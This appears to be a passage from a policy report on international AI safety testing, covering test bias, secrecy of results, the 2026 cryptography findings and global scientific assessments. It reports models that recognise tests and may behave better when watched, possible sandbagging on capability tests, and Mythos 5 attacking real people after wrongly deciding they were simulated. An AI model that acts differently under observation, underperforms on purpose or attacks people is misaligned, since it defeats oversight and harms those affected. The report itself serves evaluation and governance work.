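Rerunning only the failed attempts after repairing a task biases the score upward. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task and the fault had no effect, about 50 of 100 attempts will have failed. Rerunning those 50 will produce about 25 new passes and raise the score to about 75%, although the model has not changed. The partners should discard all attempts at the repaired task, including the passes, and run it again from the start.

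They should also do so for every model in the comparison. Other models could still use a loophole that only one has found so far, and a repair can make the task easier or harder. If money is short, they can fairly leave the task out, as long as they leave it out for every model, not just the one that had trouble with it, and report the omission and the score with and without the task.

### When the model suspects a test

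Reading records can expose a broken machine or a stolen answer, but it is much less reliable for detecting evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. A model that recognises a test could behave well during the test and differently afterwards. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in this way.

Sometimes a model writes that it suspects a test, and a scanner can find the remark. Finding no such remark is only weak evidence that the model didn't suspect a test, because it may leave some or all of its reasoning unwritten. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. One model was less likely than another to bring up being tested without being asked, but it could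 still tell test scenarios from real use, so counting remarks alone would have understated its awareness.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look there for signs that it is aware of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses such readings for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the records from Anthropic's automated behaviour audits, the readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the choices changed. This seems the right thing to ask for, because test results are misleading if a model behaves far better when it suspects a test, even if it seldom does. Frequent suspicion is not a problem if the model acts the same either way.

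In UK AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

With so few cases left in which a model shows no suspicion, a clean safety result is weaker evidence. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 runs, its true rate of misbehaviour under those conditions is probably below 0.3%. But if it treated only 40 of those runs as real, and only those resemble ordinary use, its rate in ordinary use could be as high as about 7%. Even this estimate assumes that the testers can identify those 40 runs, which they can't do just by finding the runs where the model voiced no suspicion.

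Bad behaviour is stronger evidence. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the incident that led to UK AISI's pause. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that can wrongly convince itself that a real person is simulated is also dangerous outside the laboratory.

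Success on a cyber task is also evidence of skill even if the agent knew it was being tested, as long as it found the flag by the intended route. A low score is less certain, because a model that recognises a test of dangerous skills might hold back. Usually, though, the first explanations to rule out are a broken tool or a small budget.

For safety tests, partners can measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by running the same scenario in several versions, some with obvious signs of a test and some with as few as possible, and assigning the versions at random. If misbehaviour is more common in the versions with few signs, the ordinary test results are too favourable. Equal rates are mildly reassuring, but the model may have recognised every version as a test.

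Some signs that a model is being tested are easy to remove. Testers of one public benchmark discovered only later that its error messages displayed a folder name containing the word "benchmark". Apollo Research argues that outside testers also need access to the model's internals, so that they can detect test awareness that doesn't appear in its output and try to suppress it during a test.

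## Sharing results without spreading dangerous detail

Suppose an institute reports that a model broke into 62 of 100 programs, and a colleague abroad wants to check the finding. She needs the programs, the settings and the transcripts, which record each step the model took. But if people still use the flawed programs, publishing the transcripts would help criminals by showing them 62 working break-ins. The institute could publish only the 62% figure, but then nobody else could check it.

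Published test questions can also contaminate the training data of later models. Transcripts can expose company secrets, such as the full reasoning of a closed model, and a company whose secrets appear in a government report may not offer its next model for testing.

How long a detail should stay secret depends on how long its release could do harm. A newly found way past a model's safeguards may need secrecy for only a few days, until the developer blocks it. Test questions need protection for as long as anyone uses the test, and instructions for a biological weapon need it indefinitely. An institute can therefore publish much of what it first holds back, provided it sets a date or a condition for the release.

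### The Canadian case for openness

The Canadian institute's paper of July 2026, which ISED published, makes openness the default. Evaluators publish as much as they can and hold back only details that could cause harm or spoil the test, a practice the paper calls selective disclosure. At a minimum, they should state:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents
- what they measured and how, including the marking scheme and the instructions for any judge model
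- which model they tested, in which version and with which settings
- the margin of error and the known limits of the result
- any conflict of interest, such as a tie to the developer.

The report on the Network's joint test of agents, in which Canada took part, does not meet even this seemingly easy standard, because it does not name the models.

ISED would withhold from the public tasks that contain hazardous knowledge, techniques for getting past safeguards, and part of each test set. Instead of publishing a hazardous task set, evaluators should describe how they wrote and checked the tasks, possibly with invented examples. For a biology test, they might say that 12 virologists wrote 200 questions and two others checked each answer, and show a similar question about a harmless microbe. Readers could then judge whether the test was sensible, but they couldn't find errors in the official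 answers.

Private questions also help show whether a model was trained on the public ones. Suppose an institute publishes 150 of its 200 questions and keeps a random 50 private. A new model scores 80% on the public questions and 62% on the private ones. The margin of error on the difference is about 15 points, so the 18-point gap is probably not due to chance. With only 20 private questions, the margin would be about 22 points and the same gap could be due to chance. ISED thinks evaluators have to withhold a large share of the questions anyway, because developers can use published ones to generate similar training material.

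When an institute tests a closed model, it usually has to send its questions to the developer's computers, so even private questions rarely stay private from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need protection for their tests just as companies need it for their models, and that current methods neglect protection for evaluators in particular. An institute can make the developer promise not to store the questions or train on them, but it will have trouble checking whether the developer keeps that promise.

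*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a post written soon after outside tests of GPT-4 and Claude, argues that the testers should eventually share far more, including transcripts and details of their agents, because understanding agents better makes them safer. This was more convincing when agents could do little damage, whereas an unedited transcript of a cyber test may now contain a working attack. But the argument still holds for harmless tasks and for many failures. For example, other testers can learn from a transcript in which an agent repeats the same useless command 40 times, and a criminal would gain nothing from it.

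### Deciding who sees what

ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, developers, and trusted actors such as governments. But governments don't trust one another equally. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with the Network, withhold others, and decide on the rest case by case. The table shows one way to sort the categories.

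| Material | Public | All Network members | Close allies | Developer | One government only | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Yes, without attack techniques | Yes | Yes | Yes | Methods that draw on secret intelligence | Nobody can interpret a score without them |
| Summary scores | Yes, with margins of error | Yes | Yes | Yes, before publication | Scores from classified tests | A total seldom helps an attacker |
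| Full transcripts | Samples from harmless tasks | All harmless tasks | Sensitive ones too, on request | Those of its own model, without private test items | Those that reveal classified tools | They expose grading errors, but also attacks and company secrets |
| Hazardous task sets | A description and invented examples | The same, plus the tasks for members that run the test | Yes, for vetted staff | No, except items needed for a repair | Items based on classified knowledge | Correct answers may be instructions for a weapon, and developers could train on them |
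| Unpatched weaknesses | After the repair; before that, a warning if people can protect themselves | A warning and advice | Details needed to protect their own systems | Everything about its own products, at once | Details that would help attackers and that no ally needs | Each extra holder may leak them, but only people who know can make repairs |

Some of these entries are debatable. ISED would let evaluators send methods for getting past safeguards to all Network members over a secure connection. That seems reasonable for a method the developer can block within weeks, but not for one that would take years to block. If each holder of a secret independently has a 2% chance of leaking it in any year, the chance of a leak within five years is about 18% with two holders and 64% with ten.

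Partners should agree on such a table before the test, because a government whose own company does badly may claim that more of the material is sensitive. When an institute withholds something, it should state what kind of material it is, why it is secret and when that might change. A second institute can then examine the material and announce whether it supports the conclusion. The first institute can also publish a hash of the task set, a short fingerprint computed from the file, as soon as the set is finished. If it later releases the tasks, anyone can use the hash to check that nobody has altered them.

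### Open and secret channels

The main open channel is the Network's publications, which include reports on joint tests, guidance on automated evaluation and summaries of what members agree on, such as the one UK AISI posted in February 2026. Open publication suits methods and summary scores, which become more useful as more people read them.

The UK and Canada plan to share sensitive material through Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with Australia, New Zealand and the United States. In their renewed agreement of October 2026, they promise better arrangements for sharing information, including "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to the Cabinet Office. They don't specify what they will send or how quickly. In June 2026, the Five Eyes members also issued joint public advice calling on organisations to act on cyber risks from AI.

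New Zealand is not in the Network, and the six Network members outside Five Eyes need other channels. An intelligence channel can also be awkward for the institutes that use it, because a tester may need a security clearance to read a report and may then be unable to mention it in published work or discuss it with a Kenyan colleague on the same joint test.

The public repository promised in the Paris Declaration could hold testing tools, risk assessments, stress-test results and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, according to the text from the Dutch government. The signatories did not name anyone to run it or set a starting date. They also need to decide what the protocols may contain, since a detailed one can be the kind of attack manual that ISED wants to keep from the public. Results for open-weight models, which outsiders can check, would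 be the safest first entries.

### The cryptography findings of late 2026

Cryptography protects payments, private messages and software updates with mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. In 2026, AI models helped find weaknesses in some of this mathematics. Companies found these in their own tests, not in a joint government test, but the findings show what happens when a result concerns every country but is too dangerous to publish.

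Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and promptly told the US government, according to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks had been going on since the summer and also involved Google to a lesser extent. The companies told the National Security Agency (NSA) and US CAISI that they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power.

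On December 2, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. They did not name the companies or the affected algorithms. The NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and should withstand future quantum computers.

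Two days later, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the agency had gone further in private, asking both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the NSA. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, says it is unclear whether every company complied, and mentions officials' fear that China could steal the work. The NSA disputed the reports on December 8, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

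In their statement of December 5, the companies wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They didn't mention a pause, and they defended the testing on the grounds that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

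Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that cryptography became strong through open study and repeated attack, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

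Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is some evidence for her view, although their statement doesn't make clear whether they found the same ones. The case for a pause depends on how far behind rivals are. If another country needs two more years to make the discovery, a pause might give defenders most of that time, and there would be no result to steal in the meantime. If the other country already has it, a pause only delays the warning. Goldwasser's historical argument also fits open research better than this case, because findings that only a handful of people may see don't get the wide scrutiny that made cryptography strong.

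Anthropic handled another finding differently that same week, publishing AI-assisted results on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards, on November 30. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that it had first shown the results to outside cryptographers and the US government. Because the work was public, outsiders could assess it within days. Goldwasser concluded that the attack would need astronomically powerful quantum computers to threaten today's systems. Soghoian (2026) complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the public had to assess the secret findings from "analysis and breadcrumbs".

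Many people confused the two findings. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts had to point out that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. On December 2, the American agencies could have prevented much of the confusion by adding one sentence saying that their warning did not concern the lattice research. That sentence would have given an attacker little help.

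### What a partner government could know

Britain was one of the better-informed partners. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. A government without such a channel had to rely on public statements. By December 5, they answered some of its questions:

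| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Is the discovery real? | Yes. Whitehouse called it new and valid |
| Is it the lattice research? | No, according to the NCSC and the companies |
| Is there an immediate threat to the public? | No, according to the British agency and the companies |
| Are the post-quantum standards safe from it? | Yes, according to the companies |
| Which algorithms does it affect? | The agencies and companies did not name them |
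| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | Whitehouse declined to say |
| How soon could an attack work? | No official estimate |

Whether this was enough depends on what the government had to decide. Suppose its data must stay secret for S years, replacing the old encryption takes M years, and an attack becomes possible in T years. An enemy can copy encrypted messages now and read them later, so some data is at risk if

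S + M > T

If medical records must stay secret for 20 years and their encryption takes 4 years to replace, they are at risk from an attack that arrives within 24 years. The government should start replacing the encryption whether the attack is 5 or 15 years away, and it could decide this from the public warning alone.

Digital signatures, which prove, for example, that a software update comes from its maker, are different because many only need to be secure when somebody checks them. S is then close to zero, so a four-year replacement is too slow if T is 3 but leaves plenty of time if T is 10. The government needed to know whether the discovery affected signatures, and roughly how soon. President Trump's order of June 2026 gives the most important systems until 2030 to replace their encryption keys and until 2031 to replace signatures, according to Matishak and Martin. A partner that also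 replaced encryption keys first could be delaying the more urgent work.

It could also have watched what better-informed organisations did, but they responded differently from one another. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the deadline for replacing their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, while the NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority British systems. This may be because two companies can move faster than a whole country. Claessens (2026) reports in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* that German authorities did not rule out shorter deadlines, so the warning was already influencing plans in a country outside Five Eyes.

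Some Europeans were uneasy about relying on the NSA at all. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports fears among officials and researchers that US intelligence agencies would become the final judges of whether Europe's digital infrastructure is secure. The NSA protects American systems but also breaks foreign codes, so it can have a reason unrelated to public safety to keep a weakness secret. There is no public evidence that it did so here. Britain's confirmation helped somewhat, but Britain is a close intelligence partner and got its information from the Americans. A mathematician from a country outside Five Eyes, allowed to examine the findings under secrecy rules, would have reassured other governments more.

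The United States could also have given partners a rough range for T and told them whether to start with encryption or signatures. This carries some risk, because any hint about where a weakness lies helps others look for it. But a ministry can plan its work from those two facts without seeing the mathematics.

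## Building a common scientific assessment and using it

Even when institutes share everything they safely can, someone still has to work out what the combined results mean. In their study of data leaks, for example, Singapore and South Korea found that the strongest agent was fully safe in 57% and 35% of runs, respectively. Averaging these rates gives 46%, which neither laboratory measured, and hides that the test setup can shift the result by 22 points. A fairer summary is that the agent was fully safe in between a third and three fifths of runs, depending on the setup, and that both laboratories ranked the three agents in the same order.

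Assessing AI as a whole requires hundreds of such judgements, mostly about studies that tested different models in different ways. The International AI Safety Report and a United Nations scientific panel now make these judgements.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI, and the Report is the result. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first edition came out in January 2025, followed by two short updates in October and November. The November update covered safeguards and risk management. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026.

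A team of more than 30 people writes the text. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The full draft then goes to government nominees, senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. UK AISI runs the secretariat together with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

The writers decide which comments to accept. Government nominees give only technical feedback and cannot veto a sentence, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. The Report is therefore a judgement by scientists on which governments' nominees have commented, rather than a consensus between governments. This makes it quicker to write and harder to weaken, but no government has to endorse its findings.

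For the second edition, 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN each nominated an adviser. Australia, for instance, chose Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to *International AI safety report 2026* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025). The list includes China, which is not in the Network, and every member of the Network except the United States. Three months earlier, Bengio (2025) had still counted 30 countries in *Second Key Update*. American researchers and companies still contributed to the second edition.

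The writers express doubt mostly in words rather than numbers. For each risk, they list what has changed since the last edition and which evidence is missing, and where experts disagree, they describe both positions. For example, some researchers fear that a small group could secretly tamper with a model during its development to influence how it behaves, while others expect security measures to prevent this. Readers can't tell whether "some researchers" means five people or half the field. The writers are more specific about future capabilities, giving forecasts and four OECD scenarios that range from stagnation to faster progress.

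### One claim about biological weapons

Governments have worried for years that AI could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The first uplift studies compared volunteers who had a model with others who had only internet search. They found either no effect or a small one that was generally not statistically significant.

Bengio and colleagues point out that these studies were small, may have had unrepresentative participants, and went out of date quickly as models improved. Small size alone could explain a null result. Suppose 10% of volunteers complete a task with internet search and 30% do so with a model. Researchers would need about 60 volunteers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 25 in each group, they would miss it more than half the time.

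In the second edition, the wording is stronger. Controlled studies and new benchmarks now suggest that models can give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, although larger studies still have to confirm this. Three pieces of evidence from 2025 stand out:

- OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the experts it was compared with at solving problems in virology laboratory procedures.
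- In a study by Anthropic, models without the relevant safeguards gave volunteers substantial help with harmless stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon.
- OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards as a precaution, because their tests could not exclude serious help to novices or had set off an early warning.

The Anthropic study is the most direct evidence because it measured what people managed to do. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but a finding that obliges a company to restrict its own product is more believable than one that lets it avoid restrictions. The companies' precautions add less evidence than they seem to. Anthropic's decision drew on its own tests, so treating the study and the decision as separate evidence would partly count the same thing twice.

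The assessment continued to describe the overall risk as very uncertain. A novice still has to buy equipment, obtain controlled materials and carry out difficult procedures, and experts disagree about how much protection these barriers provide. They also disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have the skills.

None of the Network's three joint tests covered biology, so governments' joint work contributed nothing to this change of wording. Part of the reason is that researchers who study or publish how AI helps with weapons may unintentionally break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, and governments often classify what they know. As a result, there is little public evidence on one of the harms that governments fear most.

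The wording on cyberattacks changed because of both test scores and real-world events. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software, and developers increasingly reported that attackers, some linked to states, were using their models. But a rise in recorded attacks could also come from better detection. The assessment therefore stated with more confidence that attackers use AI than that AI has made attacks more frequent.

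### The UN's scientific panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. The vote on the appointments was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. The members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and serve for three years, as Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington explains.

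| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Authors | More than 30 writers under a chair | The 40 members |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who comment on the draft | Vote on the members |
| Scope | Risks at the frontier of AI capabilities | Opportunities, risks and impacts |
| Output by early December 2026 | Two editions and two updates | A preliminary report |

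The panel published its preliminary report on July 1, 2026, and plans its first comprehensive one for 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The preliminary report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

The panel has a stronger claim than the Report to represent the world, since most governments voted for it. Its mandate is strictly scientific and non-political, but its members were chosen by a political vote. The Report's writers were not chosen that way, though they depend on a secretariat that the British government partly staffs. Neither arrangement proves that anyone has influenced a finding.

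Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The two groups also read much of the same research. A minister should therefore give agreement between them less weight than agreement between two unconnected groups. The Report now has a narrower scope, partly to avoid duplicating the panel's work, so the two may overlap less in future.

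### From evidence to rules and advice

Politicians can use an assessment to show that a problem deserves attention. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited the 2025 Report when he told Parliament that risks may come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. A regulator needs firmer evidence, because a company may lose access to a market over a test result.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, therefore sets requirements for the tests themselves. Evaluations should have external validity, internal validity and reproducibility. Faults such as the offline machines in the joint cyber exercise undermine internal validity. Reproducibility means that another team with the same data, code and settings gets a consistent result.

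The non-profit METR (2025) has posted a safety framework written in the Code's terms, which shows how a developer can turn such results into decisions. The developer compares its results with risk tiers, after adding a safety margin that depends on how uncertain the results are. Suppose a tier begins at a pass rate of 60%, and the developer has to add the margin of error to its score. A model that passes half of a 46-item test then counts as 64% and falls into the tier, while one that passes half of a 200-item test counts as 57% and stays below it. This rule gives developers a reason to pay for the larger test.

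Tests of a finished model come too late for some dangers, as the break-ins of summer 2026 showed. On October 12, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) proposed technical practices for companies to use while they are still developing a model. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress has outpaced several existing ways of managing risk. AISI hopes to work out good practice with developers and others rather than impose requirements, and this work could later inform formal standards. This is probably the best option for a body without legal powers, but a company can ignore any practice it dislikes.

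Seven weeks later, on November 29, the institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham with a much broader warning. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) said that companies' growing use of AI to build their next models had brought self-improvement without human involvement a lot closer. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

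The directors' view of safety techniques is close to that of Bengio and colleagues, who wrote in February that safeguards were improving but still had significant limitations. The assessment of AI that builds AI changed more. In February, Bengio and colleagues treated faster progress through automated research as one of several plausible paths, alongside a slowdown and a continuation of current trends. By November, the institute was warning its own government about such an acceleration. No single test can establish this forecast, and the directors were right to state how unsure they were.

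Burnham published the letter the next day. He announced a cabinet committee on AI and said he wanted the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" under Britain's presidency in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He proposed four guardrails: human control over AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. He also asked the institute to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, and offered its expertise to other countries. No international assessment has influenced a government this quickly, but the letter contains only one institute's judgement.

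### What it takes to accept another government's test

In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called on governments to require testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft also wants governments to align their test specifications, standards of evidence and requirements for evaluators, and to run joint tests. Governments could then recognise one another's assessments where the requirements and methods are equivalent.

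Microsoft would benefit from this proposal. A company that sells in many countries saves time and money if one test counts everywhere, and Microsoft wants governments to build on practices that the industry already has. The proposal is not purely self-serving, because a compulsory test can also delay a company's own release, although a rule limited to frontier models least burdens companies whose models are behind the frontier. The argument for aligned tests is still sound, because a small country cannot test every model itself.

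Equivalence is hard to achieve. Suppose South Korea required office agents to be fully safe in at least half of runs. The strongest agent in the data leak study would pass by Singapore's figure and fail by South Korea's own. If two institutes that worked together on a study can differ this much, a government should not accept a foreign failure rate just because the test has the same name.

What a government needs depends on the kind of result:

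| Result from abroad | What the accepting government needs |
|---|---|
| The model carried out a particular attack | The transcript and enough detail to repeat the attack |
| Model A is safer than model B | Proof that both models had the same tasks and comparable settings, with results for each task |
| The model fails in 5% of cases | The full protocol and logs, and evidence that both institutes get similar rates for the same model |
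| The testers found no danger | All of that, plus the level of access, the budget, the time spent, and evidence that the test would have revealed the danger |

Governments can accept a report that a model is dangerous much more easily than a report that it is safe. Believing a false report of an attack loses them a few days trying to repeat it, whereas a government that wrongly considers a model harmless may discover the mistake only after an accident.

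Two institutes can first check whether their scores agree by running the same open-weight model on the same tasks. If those scores differ by ten points, neither institute should rely on the other's five-point margin of error for a closed model. A government that accepts another's results should also be able to have a sample of the closed-model tests repeated, at least by an institute it trusts that has access to the model.

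For the second country to use the result, the tested version has to be the one on sale, with the same safeguards, and the developer or the first institute has to report any changes. The test also has to cover the languages that people in the second country use. In the joint test of agents, a pass in English would have been poor evidence of how the agents performed in Telugu. If the first government's own companies built the model, that government's partners need to know who could have delayed or altered the result.

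Governments already have a precedent for accepting each other's test results, in chemical safety. Under a 1981 OECD agreement, a member accepts safety data from another member's laboratories if the laboratories followed common test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice. National inspectors check the laboratories. AI institutes have common guidance for part of their work but no comparable system of inspection. AI models also change with software updates, so their test results may go out of date sooner than those for chemicals.

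Governments pay attention to each other's results even without a formal agreement. When UK AISI found in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A government needs far less trust in a foreign finding to treat it as a warning than to let a product onto the market because of it.

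### Whether assessments arrive too late

A yearly report may be too infrequent for a field that changes every month. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) quotes Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, as saying that the speed of the technology compared with that of governments keeps her up at night. The second edition draws on evidence from before December 2025. If the third edition appears in February 2027, a minister who consults the second just before then will be relying on evidence at least 14 months old.

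Old evidence is most misleading about what models cannot do. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. That summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside organisations during the companies' own tests. The statement may still have been correct, because Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as leaving people with no clear way to regain it, and those incidents were less serious than that. But it would have given a minister little reason to prepare for such incidents.

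Findings that a model can do something stay valid longer than findings that it can't. If a model could solve laboratory problems better than most virologists in 2025, anyone with access to the same version can still use that skill. Readers of an older assessment should therefore treat the capabilities it found as a minimum and check its reassurances against newer tests.

The writers deal with the problem of speed mainly by publishing updates between editions. Bengio says he aims to keep giving decision-makers timely information, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. Institutes can publish even faster. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came out a week after the model did.

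A quick review can miss weaknesses in the evidence that specialists would notice with more time. For example, a quick summary of the first uplift studies could easily have led ministers to believe that AI gave weapon makers no real help, when the studies were too small to show that. A government still should not wait for the next yearly assessment before responding to a new danger, so it seems best to use the assessment to understand the evidence and rapid tests to decide when to act.

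Faster reports also cannot remove what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for firm evidence leave people exposed to harm. According to beSpacific's *UN*, the UN panel likewise warns that firm evidence may arrive too late to use. How long to wait depends partly on how much risk a government will accept.

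### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Suppose every government agrees that a model raises untrained volunteers' success rate on a task that stands in for weapons work from 10% to 30%. One government might keep the model from the public, while another might allow it with filters because medical researchers need the same skills. No further test would settle their disagreement. This is one reason to leave policy recommendations out of scientific assessments, as the Report does.

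If governments set no limits, developers set their own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have thresholds for biological risk, and in 2025 each decided for itself that a model needed stronger safeguards. Under the framework METR posted, a release can go ahead only when the risk is "deemed acceptable". Outside assessment is optional, and the people who bear the risk may have no part in the decision.

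Supporters of joint measurement can reply that governments don't need a common limit to benefit from common tests. In the OECD system for chemicals, governments accept the same data and still make their own decisions. Common data also makes policy differences easier to see. If one government sets its limit at 30% and its neighbours set theirs at 20%, its voters can ask why.

Graduated limits may make some agreement between governments possible. Jackson asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* which forms of AI-driven AI development call for stronger safeguards than routine work. Microsoft similarly proposes limits that tighten as AI systems do more of this development without people. Two governments could agree that a fully automated cycle of improvement needs stricter control than an AI programming assistant, even if they disagree about where each stage begins.

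Separate national limits work reasonably well for a danger that stays within one country, such as a faulty customer-service agent, but a government that accepts a higher risk of an engineered pandemic also exposes its neighbours. For dangers that cross borders, governments would have to agree on a limit as well as a test. Burnham's proposed compact could include such a limit, but his four guardrails do not yet specify how much risk is too much.
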